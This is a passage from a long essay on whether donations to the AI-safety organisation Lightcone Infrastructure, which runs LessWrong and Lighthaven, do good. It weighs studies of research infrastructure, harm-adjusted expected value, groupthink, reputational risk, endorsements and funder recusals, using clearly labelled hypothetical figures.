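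After the move, citations rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the method. The gain grew from about 40% in the first years to more than 125% after ten. It was 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*.

In one of the analyses, the 108 articles received about twice as many citations as the comparison group, even apart from any effect of the centre. An evaluator who simply compared articles inside and outside the centre would have given it credit for the quality of the research. It is easy to make the same error with a forum by crediting it with the success of its best writers.

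Furman and Stern also tested for displacement. If scientists had merely switched to the newly available materials, related articles by the same authors should have lost citations. Those articles gained citations instead.

They then compared the cost of adding a material to the centre, which they put at $10,000, with the cost of funding new research. At a top biology department, new research cost about $2,887 per citation.

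| Article whose material joins the centre | Extra citations over five years | Cost per extra citation | Advantage over new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a department outside the top ten | 9.7 | $1,031 | 2.8 times |
| From a top-ten department | 16.7 | $599 | 4.8 times |
| Typical of all articles in the study | 30.1 | $332 | 8.7 times |
| Typical of those whose materials moved | 41.0 | $244 | 11.8 times |

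This supports the main argument for infrastructure, that a dollar spent on shared services can do more than a dollar spent on research. Furman and Stern cautiously used the top of the range for the centre's costs and a low estimate of the gain in citations.

Even so, the comparison favours the centre in two ways. Citations are a poor common unit because a new project also produces knowledge, while the centre helps people find and use knowledge that already exists. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the later research that did the citing. The $10,000 is the cost of adding one more material to a centre that is already running, so the table applies to expanding infrastructure, not to founding it or saving it from closure.

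### What carries over to AI safety

These studies mostly compare a service with its absence. Political scientists lost their meeting altogether, and engineers who joined Bitnet had been relying on telephones, fax machines and the post. A funder should instead compare Lighthaven with a hotel and LessWrong with the rest of the internet.

Suppose a conference moved from Lighthaven to a hotel would keep four-fifths of its effect on collaboration. The political science result implies that holding a conference raises a participant's chance of a new collaboration by about 18%. Lighthaven would then contribute a fifth of that increase, or under 4%. At the scale of the cancelled meeting, it would be responsible for about 15 pairs instead of 76. Lighthaven may do better, since its designers were trying to encourage small conversations, but none of the studies tested the effect of a building's design.

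AI safety is also far smaller than political science. The cancelled meeting normally attracts authors from more than 700 institutions, whereas many AI safety researchers live in a few cities and know one another, so a conference can introduce them to fewer new collaborators. But the Harvard participants worked within one medical school system, had a searchable directory of their colleagues, and still seemed to benefit from an evening together. And because AI safety is growing fast, it keeps adding people who don't know anyone in the field.

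The finding about who benefits carries over best to AI safety. Bitnet helped middle-ranked universities, the centre did more for articles in lesser-known journals, and the cancelled conference mattered most for links between institutions. So in AI safety, a forum or venue probably helps capable people outside the main organisations most. A donor who cares only about a few famous researchers should expect less from infrastructure than these studies suggest, since those researchers can already reach anyone they want.

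The cost comparison for biological materials applies poorly to LessWrong because anyone can copy its old essays, so they would survive its closure. A laboratory that loses a cell line can't download another and may never replace it. Shared datasets, testing software and collections of AI models with known flaws resemble the centre's materials more closely, because other researchers need the items themselves, in working order, before they can build on them.

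None of these results justifies raising the assumed gain in researchers' productivity, because a 16% or 40% change in who writes with whom could come with a much smaller change in total output, or none.

### Experiments worth running

Event organisers could estimate the effect of attending by choosing some participants at random. A conference with too many good applicants could admit the strongest as usual, then fill the last places by lottery from among those it finds hard to rank. Two years later, an evaluator would compare the new collaborations, papers and jobs of the lottery's winners and losers. This would measure the value of a few more places, which is closer to what an extra donation buys than the average value of a place.

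The lottery would need a lot of people. Suppose 15% of those who lose it find a new co-author anyway, and attending the conference raises that share by 2.4 percentage points, the increase found in political science. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the lottery would need roughly 3,500 people in each group, which is more than the whole field could supply. Detecting an increase from 15% to 25% would take about 250 in each group, but even that would require pooling results from several events. Finding no effect at a single conference would therefore be very weak evidence that there was none.

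Organisers could also copy the Harvard design and assign people to discussion groups at random. This excludes nobody and costs almost nothing, but it too would need many events, because 402 participants produced only eight extra pairs at Harvard. Neither design compares Lighthaven with a hotel. A conference series could do that by choosing between them at random each year, but organisers who like Lighthaven enough to book it are unlikely to agree.

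LessWrong can run larger experiments because it has thousands of new posts a year. When the team made quick takes more prominent in 2023, it could have started with a random half of readers, but readers reply to each other, so the change would soon have affected the rest. Choosing posts at random avoids much of this problem. The site could recommend a random set of older alignment posts for a month, then compare the comments, links and citations they later received with those of similar posts it left alone. This would give a donor some evidence on whether development work, which most money above the survival line would pay for, improves the forum.

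An evaluator could measure LessWrong's effect on productivity directly by paying a random half of a group of researchers to stay off the site for a month. The payments they demanded would also show how much they value it. But output varies a lot between people. If it typically differs from the average by half, detecting a 0.5% change would take more than 150,000 people in each group, and even a 3% change would take more than 4,000. The experiment could therefore detect a large benefit or a serious distraction, but not the small changes on which the research-year estimate depends.

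Evaluators can also learn from moves and closures, which happen without anyone designing an experiment. MATS's summer programme left a venue it had shared with other groups, so its fellows may now meet fewer people from outside. Suppose the share of fellows who go on to write with someone outside the programme falls from 30% to 22%, while the share at a similar programme that did not move falls from 28% to 26%. The move would then account for six of the eight percentage points. One programme is a small sample, and MATS was growing at the same time. But its past fellows' papers are public, so an evaluator could already collect the figures from before the move.

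The same approach would work if LessWrong ever closed or cut its staff, provided someone prepared for it. Lightcone could ask a few hundred regular writers for permission to contact them later, and record what they publish and where. If the site then closed, an evaluator could look for those writers' work on blogs, in journals and in chat groups, and find out how much of it had stopped.

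## Check whether more influence would do harm

The estimates so far count readers, survey mentions and bookings as benefits, but these figures measure how much influence a service has. A forum that led people to build dangerous AI faster could have the same traffic as one that led them to build it more carefully. In Lightcone Infrastructure's late-2024 appeal, Habryka called traffic a "sign of life" that is nowhere near proof of a large positive impact. He also guessed that the social circles around LessWrong do about as much harm as good, "with unclear overall sign", though he thinks Lightcone has reduced the harm.

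### Adjusting for the chance of harm

Suppose a project will do either an amount of good B or an equal amount of harm, and the probability of harm is p. Its expected value is:

(1 − p) × B − p × B = (1 − 2p) × B

The invented forum from earlier produced 11 research years per $1 million when it did good, while hiring produced five. The last column shows the result if the possible harm is three times as large as the benefit.

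| Chance of harm (p) | Share of the benefit left | Research years per $1 million | If harm is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 4.4 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | −11 |

If hiring researchers carries no risk, it has a higher expected value than the forum once p, the probability that the forum does harm, exceeds 27%. So a donor can be 70% sure that a forum does good and still have reason to fund researchers instead. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, the forum's expected value falls to zero when p is 25%.

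A donor has to estimate p for LessWrong from the specific ways the site and its parent organisation could do harm, because there is no figure to look up.

### Ideas and people that reach AI companies

Lightcone Infrastructure presents its influence on AI companies as a success. It says that ideas from LessWrong have clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of five big developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, posted on LessWrong early on and credits Yudkowsky with leading him to work on artificial general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a workshop with Habryka on reasoning in 2015. Many of Anthropic's leaders read LessWrong or write for it.

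A critic can use the same facts to point out that these people knew the warnings and went on to build the technology. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, which helped the company get started, according to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) explains why Lightcone closed a shared workspace in Berkeley. In it, Habryka writes that people worried about AI played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better if none of the three existed.

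Readers of that post disagreed about the size of the effect. One thought the community had brought advanced AI forward by about five years. Another put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at about 3%, because cheaper hardware would have let someone else try the same methods by then. A third had come to think AI was much less dangerous, and so judged the community's influence massively positive. People therefore disagree about whether the influence was good or bad partly because they disagree about how hard AI is to align. If it is fairly easy, the world gains from having people who worry about AI's dangers in charge of the companies.

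DeepMind and OpenAI both predate the 2017 relaunch of LessWrong, so the current team deserves little blame for their existence and little credit for influencing their founders.

The speed-up that matters to a donor today is the one a larger forum would cause from now on. It is probably very small, because AI companies have far more money and staff than in 2015, but even a small speed-up could matter. At 2026 spending, the field pays for roughly 9,250 research years annually, so it produces the invented forum's 11 years of research in about ten hours. If the forum brought dangerous AI forward by ten hours each year, the lost preparation time would cancel its whole benefit. A ten-hour delay would double the benefit, and nobody could detect a change that small in either direction.

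Individual cases are just as hard to judge. A forum post helped bring Evan Hubinger into alignment research, and he now leads alignment science at Anthropic. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives, Hubinger publicly agreed and said Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). LessWrong's part in Hubinger's career counts as a benefit if he is making the company safer, but as a harm if his presence makes it look safer than it is.

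### Groupthink

LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of users with more karma, and it lets authors moderate the comments on their own posts. One critic of the late-2024 appeal thinks both features encourage groupthink in a way that ordinary blogs don't. If the critic is right, a big increase in activity on the site would do harm even if it drew no activity away from other sites.

Habryka defends weighted voting by arguing that when a Reddit post becomes popular, crowds of newcomers vote on it, so its score is a poor measure of what regular readers think. This defence is reasonable, but it partly supports the criticism, because giving established users extra weight makes scores more consistent by making those users harder to outvote.

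The site's forecasting record is mixed. In its appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure praises the community for its early interest in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. But a footnote lists among the community's worst predictions "neural nets not promising", that politics was unimportant, and that people should solve alignment instead of trying to delay superintelligent AI. Such mistakes are harmful because they affect what researchers choose to work on. If many people made them because they were reading the same forum, the damage could easily exceed the benefit of saving each of them a few hours.

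Meeting in person may cause similar problems. In 2022 Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in the Berkeley social scene, and that many said they did better work after getting away from it. He wasn't sure the evidence would support them. He also described influential people asking him to delete or discourage posts, including posts where people said OpenAI didn't take alignment seriously. Those who asked usually seemed worried about reputation. He found the posts harmless, and worried that his own efforts to make LessWrong look respectable had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there.

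### Who people associate with the warning

Concern for reputation is reasonable, though. In a comment announcing a gift to Lightcone, Daniel Kokotajlo described how the site could still prove to have done more harm than good. In his scenario, the outcome for humanity may depend on whether the US president and his advisers take the danger seriously at the crucial moment. That may depend on whether they associate the idea with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI scientists, or with "nerdy weirdos like many of us here".

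Recent coverage makes the worry more plausible. In 2025 the press repeatedly connected the rationalists with the Zizians, a breakaway group it has linked to several killings. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) complained that Metz's Times profile of the rationalists left out the Zizians. The profile was gentler, but it still called Lighthaven a "temple".

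Coxon's resignation brought more attention to the community. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that the community's history of abusive experiments and sympathy for autocracy matters now that its alumni are asking the public to trust them about AI. Within two days Huxiu had published a Chinese translation, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). The summary above the translation says that those who assess AI risk and those they assess belong to the same small circle, and calls for compulsory disclosure of interests and outside checks. The field has some protection of this kind, since grant evaluators who are friends of Lightcone abstain from recommending money for it, but readers in Beijing or Washington are unlikely to know that.

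Politicians are still listening to warnings about AI. More than twenty members of the US Congress called for action after Coxon's warning, according to Huxiu. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video in which he asked Yudkowsky and others whether AI endangers humanity. This example comes from a hostile newsletter article, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), which might have been expected to omit it. Some critics also distinguish the cause from the community. *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie, 2025) attacks the group's excesses but says that "Thinking about AI safety is good."

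The strongest evidence that concerns about association hurt Lightcone comes from its partners. *Deciding to Win* asked it to print a disclaimer saying that hiring Lightcone implied no support for its other activities or philosophical views. Lightcone also blames its funders' political and reputational constraints for the loss of its largest grants. These cases show that some organisations fear being associated with Lightcone, but not that voters or officials trust AI safety less because of that association.

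Even a slight loss of trust would matter. If the association lowered the chance of passing the law in Thomas Larsen's example from 4% to 3.8%, the loss would equal about 12 years of average research. That is slightly more than the hypothetical forum adds with $1 million.

However, other people can deliver the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow sponsored by ControlAI drew 1.8 million. A donor worried about image could support LessWrong as a place for researchers to talk and pay someone else to address the public. Refusing to fund the forum would help less, because journalists can write about the community's past whether or not the site stays open.

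### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave Lightcone a large public audience for a forecast that Habryka thinks is wrong in places. He agrees with critics that its timelines are too short, and he considers some of its forecasting models confused. He also finds its happier ending, in which people slow down and end up with a safe superintelligence, far too optimistic. He still thinks the future will look more like *AI 2027* than like any other story he has read.

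If the predicted events don't happen on time, people who remember the title may dismiss better warnings later. A company or government that believes the dates may race to build advanced AI first. But a warning that comes a few years early leaves time to prepare, and a vague one might have attracted hardly any readers. Habryka gave his opinion in December 2025, and the year in the title hasn't begun, so the forecast may still prove more accurate than he expected.

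Lightcone's 15% share of the project was worth $2.25 million on the 80,000 Hours benchmark if the attention did good. A 30% chance of equally large harm lowers the expected value to $900,000. Lightcone plans to work on a sequel, so this risk applies to future donations too. The risk is easier to control than those of an open forum, because Lightcone decides which documents to promote and can ask for changes before it agrees to help.

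### Sam Altman at Lighthaven

In October 2025 Lighthaven hosted the Progress Conference, a meeting about technological and economic progress run by a group of eight outside organisations led by the Roots of Progress Institute. The institute's *Announcing Progress Conference 2025* listed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a keynote speaker. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him there. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, they discussed, among other things, why Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also spoke, according to an attendee's account, *Inside the Minds Building the Future*.

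Two weeks later, Samin (2025) cited the event in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* as one reason not to donate. Lighthaven's website says it exists to "improve humanity's long-term trajectory", and people had donated on that understanding. Some of Samin's friends regretted their gifts when they learned that Habryka would also rent the venue, perhaps at a higher price, to AI companies recruiting staff to make AI more capable. Samin compares such gifts to donating to a Marriott hotel.

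Habryka replied that this was "technically true", but that the price was what mattered. He might charge three or four times the usual cost of hosting such an event, or more, and the money could cover a large part of Lightcone's operating costs for many months. He argued that at a high enough price, the company would lose more than it gained. He also thinks it is good to invite people like Altman to such conferences, and hopes Lighthaven will lead to conversations with many people he believes are harming the world.

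A commenter noticed a gap in his argument about price. A company will pay only if it expects to gain more than it spends, so it would lose on the deal only if it misjudged it. For a donor, the better test is whether Lightcone can do more good with the fee than the company does harm with its recruits.

Suppose an event adds $20,000 to Lighthaven's costs and Lightcone charges $80,000. That covers about eight days of the venue's running costs, so only a very large event or a much higher price would cover Habryka's "many months". The remaining $60,000 would fund about 0.3 years of safety research. If the event brings a company even one engineer for one extra year, and that work does as much harm as a year of safety research does good, the deal does more harm than good. If the company would have hired the same engineer at a hotel event anyway, Lightcone gains $60,000 without adding to the harm.

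The Altman interview is a milder case. Cowen could have recorded it anywhere, and the conference would presumably have found another venue. One commenter still objected that people at such an event assume good faith, and that Altman should face social exclusion for what OpenAI did to its nonprofit. But exclusion works only if most people take part, and most of the conference's hosts have no connection to AI safety. The hosts booked Lighthaven again for October 2026, according to Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026*.

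Samin's other main complaint is about trust. Samin told Habryka about a third party's plans, then asked him not to use the information except to coordinate with that party. Habryka refused. He says he usually honours requests for secrecy made after he has heard the information if he would have agreed to them in advance, but this one went much further and would have restricted his own planning. Samin doesn't know of any time Habryka used the information against anyone. Habryka also said that staff never read private messages on LessWrong unless a user reports one as spam, though the site has no special safeguards to stop them. The dispute is a reason for people who share sensitive plans with Lightcone to ask about confidentiality first, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a donation to the forum does good.

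LessWrong's response to the post is weak evidence about groupthink. Within a day or so, the post had a score of −60 and Habryka's main reply had 56. Habryka urged readers to vote down the post and Samin's comments, but several critics gave specific reasons for their objections, such as the post's thin evidence and its use of a fictional character as a standard of conduct. Samin wrote the post at the start of a residency at Lighthaven, and one commenter took Samin's confidence in doing so as a sign of Habryka's good faith. *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, the later version of the post, reports in an edit that Lightcone has since banned Samin from the venue, but does not give Lightcone's reason.

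### Whether direct work is safer

Hiring researchers also carries risk. Habryka's best example of harm in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* is alignment research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He guesses that this work removed an obstacle to selling AI products, and so caused a huge rise in investment. Policy work can do harm too. For example, Dickens's low opinion of the Horizon Institute, a policy group, corresponds to a p just above 0.5.

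A fair comparison discounts both options. The forum's 11 research years beat hiring's five as long as its chance of harm stays below these limits:

| Chance that the hired researchers do harm | Highest chance of harm at which the forum still wins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 41% |

One disadvantage of infrastructure is that an open forum helps whoever uses it, whereas a donor can read a research proposal and turn it down. Suppose 20% of the field's projects are harmful, and each does as much harm as each of the others does good. A service that helps them all equally then has 60% of its apparent benefit, meaning the benefit it would have if every project did good. A donor who can spot and avoid half of the harmful projects funds a group in which 11% are harmful, and keeps 78%. The forum would therefore need about 30% more apparent benefit per dollar to match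 the donor's grants.

Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices largely out of concern that more influence would do harm. The offices had cost about $1.4 million a year, and 500 to 600 people had used them. Habryka and Pace had let in many people because they were in good standing with the effective altruism movement, even when the two weren't excited about their work. After the collapse of FTX, Habryka no longer trusted the movement enough to keep growing everything around him "pretty indiscriminately". Pace wanted to be much more selective about whom his work helped.

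Grantmaking software allows more selection, and Lighthaven can refuse a booking. LessWrong's moderators reject many posts, but they can't decide who reads the rest. Selection also has drawbacks. Habryka regretted giving in to social pressure to keep interesting but awkward people out of the offices, and stricter entry requirements for a forum could make groupthink worse.

Closing a service also does not always prevent the harm. One commenter believed that the organisations in the Berkeley offices had found money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders. An estimated 56% of LessWrong's value would survive elsewhere if it closed. If the same share of its groupthink and recruitment to AI companies also moved to other sites, a donor who let the forum close would give up 44% of its benefit and prevent only about 44% of its harm.

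## Combine the estimates and choose

Estimates of benefit, substitutes and harm help a donor only once they apply to a particular gift. One way to apply them is:

1. Find out what the gift would pay for, given what the organisation has already raised.
2. Estimate the benefit in a unit that also suits the alternatives, such as research years.
3. Take off whatever users would have got without the gift.
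4. Multiply by 1 − 2p, where p is the chance that the project does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good.
5. Put the best available research or policy grant through the same steps.
6. Change one input at a time. If a change reverses the answer, look into that input before giving.

### A gift of $100,000

Suppose a donor is considering giving $100,000 to the hypothetical forum, which costs $1 million a year and produces 11 research years, or 1.1 per $100,000. The same money would buy half a year of research at $200,000 a year.

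In the table, a figure is "measured" if someone counted it, "estimated" if someone worked it out from related figures, and "assumed" if someone picked a plausible number. The low case is the worst for the forum.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the forum | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Measured, roughly, from LessWrong's spending |
| Average benefit of $100,000, in research years | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | Assumed |
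| Value of this gift compared with an average one | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Assumed (low and central), estimated (high) |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 85% | 56% | 30% | Assumed |
| Chance of harm | 30% | 10% | 5% | Assumed |
| **Research years from the gift** | **0.006** | **0.19** | **3.9** | |
| Research years from the best alternative | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Assumed |

The average benefit is lowest if the forum brings in no new researchers and highest if it brings in ten a year. In the low case, the alternative is worth five times as much as average research, which is Dickens's made-up figure for good policy work. In the high case, the alternative is research, half of which other funders would have paid for anyway.

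How this gift compares with an average one depends on how close the forum is to closing. If the forum is safe, the money buys extra features, which are worth between a fifth and three-quarters as much as average spending under Rose's guess about diminishing returns. If the forum is close to closing, the gift can be worth more than average. For example, if the donor can estimate everyone else's total contributions to within a $400,000 range around the amount the forum needs to survive, a $100,000 gift has a 25% chance of saving all 11 research years. Its expected value is then 2.75 research years, or 2.5 times the average.

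In the central case the gift produces 1.1 × 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.19 research years, so the donor should pay for research instead. The low case comes to about 12 hours of work and the high case to almost four years. Both extremes are unlikely, because the low case needs four unfavourable values and the high case needs four favourable ones. If each favourable value had an independent one-in-ten chance, all four would occur together one time in 10,000.

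Changing one input at a time is more useful:

| Input changed from the central case | Result at its low value | Result at its high value | Can it beat 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit | 0.09 | 0.44 | No |
| Value compared with an average gift | 0.08 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 0.07 | 0.31 | No |
| Chance of harm | 0.10 | 0.22 | No |

Lowering the value of the alternative to 0.25 doesn't change the answer either; only the forum's financial position does. With the other inputs at their central values, the gift beats research if it is worth about 1.3 times an average gift, which requires a 13% chance of preventing the forum's closure. A donor who accepts Dickens's figure for policy would need that chance to be about 65%.

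Different assumptions would change these thresholds, but the organisation's financial position is the easiest input to check. The donor could ask about cash and pledges, and could also promise $100,000 on condition that it closes the remaining gap. Lightcone, for example, counts firm commitments when deciding whether it can carry on. But if every donor waits to be the last, the organisation may run out of money before any of them pays.

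New wealth at AI companies could fill such gaps. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has sold shares to the public since October. However, Habryka told a commenter on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 appeal that he wouldn't want more than about 40% of its funding to come from AI companies or their current staff, except DeepMind's safety staff. He worries that such donors would think alike and could jointly pressure Lightcone. On a $2 million budget, other donors would have to give about $1.2 million, although he expects the new wealth to free up some of their money too.

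A donor might also hold money back in case AI companies crash and much of the field's funding disappears. Chen asked several people how likely these companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Suppose that a dollar would do three times as much good after a crash, and the same good as now if there is no crash. With a 10% chance of a crash, a dollar held for two years would do 1.2 times as much good on average. At Habryka's discount rate of 15% a year, Lightcone would need 1.32 times as much to make up for the delay, so the donor should give now unless the chance of a crash is above about 16%.

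### How informed donors chose

Mowshowitz and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, both support Lightcone but disagree about what extra money would do. When Mowshowitz ranked it first in 2025, he believed it could take more than ten times its yearly cost of about $3 million and still get excellent returns, for example by paying off its mortgage and buying neighbouring buildings. Greenblatt gave $3,000 to the late-2024 appeal but doubted the value of raising more than about $3 million.

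That campaign never reached Greenblatt's limit. Lightcone needed less for 2026, so a donor who shares his reasoning should replace the $3 million with whatever Lightcone now needs to avoid major cuts.

Mowshowitz's ranking is a year old. On 1 December, he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he hadn't had time to renew his long review of nonprofits, and instead updated his top picks, with a focus on Lightcone Commons. The post begins with Balsa Research's appeal for $650,000. He works with Balsa, a policy group, so he now has a fundraising interest of his own.

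Manifund's regranting programme allows a fairer comparison because it gives experts a budget to spend on projects of their choice. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant. In the year from spring 2025, 14 regrantors gave away about $2 million. Four gave to Lightcone and five to Forethought, which researches how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI.

| Regrantor | Lightcone | Forethought |
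|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Bates | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | $25,000 | – |
| Thomas Larsen | $10,000 | – |
| Neel Nanda | – | $200,000 |
| Ethan Perez | – | $100,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | – | $5,000 |
| Total | $135,000 | $365,000 |

Lightcone received about 7% of the money and was the third-largest recipient. Mangla and Larsen both pointed out that it struggles to get money from the usual funders. Both disclosed possible conflicts of interest. Mangla works at the AI Futures Project, which was working with Lightcone on new projects, and Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*. Hobbhahn had meant to fund individual researchers, but he thought Lighthaven was worth supporting and gave it about half of what he had left.

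Kidd made no grant, but this is weak evidence of his opinion. He runs MATS, which was Lighthaven's largest client, and a grant to his own landlord would have looked bad. Nanda's choice is more informative. In 2024 he gave $50 on Lightcone Infrastructure's Manifund page, saying that he had benefited from its work but wasn't sure it was a good use of extra money. In February 2026 he gave Forethought $200,000 after asking it to apply. Samin, who later campaigned against donating to Lightcone, also gave $50 in 2024, and said LessWrong was the most-visited website on Samin's phone.

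Other donors valued only part of what Lightcone does. Steven Byrnes, a full-time alignment researcher, gave $3,250 in 2023 and expected Lightcone to be his main or only donation to reduce AI risk. He gave to support the forum and had little opinion about the venue, Lighthaven. Another supporter would recommend the venue but not the forum. Dickens preferred policy to both.

These choices are consistent with the calculation above. Many people who know Lightcone well think it does good work, but fewer think it is the best place for their next large gift.

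### Whether users should pay

Many donors gave to Lightcone Infrastructure because they had used LessWrong for years and thought they should pay something for it, not because they were looking for the most effective charity. Lightcone itself argues that users should pay something for the site, separately from its claims about impact.

Economists call a service a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to make anyone pay. Suppose ten people use a forum, and every $100 it receives makes it worth $30 more to each of them. A user who gives $100 gets back only $30 in value, while the other nine gain $270 in total.

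| What the ten users do | Result for each user |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives | $0 |
| All ten give $100 | Gains $300, pays $100, and is $200 better off |
| Nine give $100 | The nine are $170 better off, and the tenth is $270 better off |

Each user does best by letting the others pay, but if they all do that, they lose $200 each. All ten are better off under a rule that everyone gives $100. Each has a good reason to follow it, because they would be doing their part in an arrangement that benefits them.

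In this example, a $100 gift to the forum produces $300 of benefit, but that doesn't show that the gift is the most effective one. If another charity would produce $500 of benefit with the same money, a donor who wants to do the most good should choose that charity, even though the forum's users have reason to pay for the forum.

LessWrong resembles the example because reading it is free. Habryka said in a comment on Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal that the previous campaign had about 600 donors, who gave more than $3,000 each on average. If the site has 3,000 active users, at least 80% of them gave nothing, and if it has 30,000, at least 98% gave nothing. One reluctant donor objected that forums and conference centres "are not typical market failures". Another commenter answered that LessWrong, unlike most large forums, doesn't run on advertising, which creates bad incentives. This is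 a good answer for the forum but not for Lighthaven, which can and mostly does charge for its rooms.

Organisations can also help Lighthaven by booking it. Habryka guessed that in many weeks of 2026, a $100,000 booking would be worth as much to Lightcone as a $70,000 donation, because MATS had left so many rooms free. A group that would otherwise spend the same money on an equally good hotel could help this way at no extra cost.

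Some users have tried to work out their fair share. Austin Chen, for example, estimated that LessWrong and Lighthaven were worth about $200 a month to him, compared this with the price of a climbing gym, and gave $5,000 for roughly two years of past use. But his Manifund account held both his own money and a $50,000 grantmaking budget, so the gift is weak evidence of what he would have paid from his own money.

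One commenter rejected the whole argument, arguing that LessWrong's value comes mainly from its writers and not from the team that runs it. This is a fair point about writers. Someone whose time is worth $50 an hour and who spends ten hours on a useful post has contributed $500. But readers who never write make no such contribution, and writers also need a working site.

A fair share also depends on what people can afford. A researcher who credited Lighthaven with an important paper thought giving less than $1,000 would be free-riding, but had recently received a large medical bill. Habryka suggested a symbolic amount and told the researcher to build up savings first.

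The argument can't justify a very large gift, because few people get close to $100,000 of personal benefit from a forum. Ngo at first saw himself as donating on behalf of the whole AI safety community, and later moved towards projects he was unusually well placed to judge. He told Habryka that LessWrong deserved money for its past work, but also that he usually regretted giving on the community's behalf. A donor with $100,000 could pay perhaps $3,000 for their own use of the forum, then decide on the other $97,000 by its expected effect.

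### How much endorsements prove

Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 appeal names 13 well-informed people who have given to it or strongly recommended it. At least five are directly connected to its work. Mowshowitz sits on the board of its former parent. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, and Lightcone built the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. The list also includes Greenblatt, without mentioning his $3 million limit, and Ngo, who had decided not to give again.

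Alexander also advertised the appeal on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Open Thread 413* praises Lightcone for maintaining things his readers enjoy, including the *AI 2027* website. This wasn't improper, but he would probably have recommended Lightcone even if it were a good option but not the best.

An endorsement of Lightcone is weaker evidence when it comes from a friend of the staff. As a rough illustration, suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that Lightcone is among the best options. If a friend would endorse it 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't, the friend's endorsement raises the donor's estimate only to 39%. An endorsement from a stranger who would give one 50% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't raises the estimate to 68%.

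Five friends with independent opinions would raise the estimate to 76%. If they all formed their opinions in the same conversations, the five opinions together provide little more evidence than one, and the estimate stays near 39%. Many of Lightcone's supporters read the same forum and attend the same events, so a donor should treat them as closer to one opinion than to five.

Rose is a better witness than most because he evaluated Lightcone as part of his job and didn't feel indebted to it. He also recalled no significant contact with it when it would have helped him most. He still had an interest in believing that his employer's past grants had worked, but he praised Lightcone while doubting the value of extra funding, and that view deserves more weight than another grateful user's praise.

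People who use the service have useful evidence about substitutes that strangers lack. Byrnes, for example, has repeatedly considered publishing in journals or on Substack, and decided against it partly because the forum's comments help his research so much. A donor should rely on these details more than on users' rankings, because Byrnes can describe his own work much better than he can compare Lightcone with a think tank.

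#### Recusals at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to deal with personal ties by making evaluators who have them abstain. Lightcone Infrastructure says that about half of the evaluators have historically had to abstain from evaluating it. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with 12 evaluators in three groups. They recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone, the fifth-largest amount on the published list. The main group of six evaluators recommended $1,245,000 of this.

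The group that included Mowshowitz recommended only $26,000. Since he ranked Lightcone first that year, he may well have had to abstain, but the fund doesn't publish who abstained. The pattern was reversed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main group, which included two of the institute's leaders, Soares and Malo Bourgon, recommended $46,000, while Mowshowitz's group recommended $1,561,000.

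If recusals explain these gaps, the remaining recommendations are probably more trustworthy, but the amounts are harder to interpret because Lightcone might have received considerably more if the absent evaluators had taken part and agreed with the others. Some bias could also remain, since an evaluator with no friends on the staff may still read LessWrong every day.

A larger recommendation also doesn't mean that the next donor should prefer that organisation. The same round recommended $548,000 for METR, which tests advanced AI models, less than half of Lightcone's amount. The evaluators thought that Lightcone could use more money well than METR could, but once the S-Process has divided the money, the next dollar should be worth about the same at either. Tallinn's deduction for the old FTX debt is a reason to favour Lightcone, however, because it probably left Lightcone with less than the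 evaluators thought best.

#### Funders who stay away

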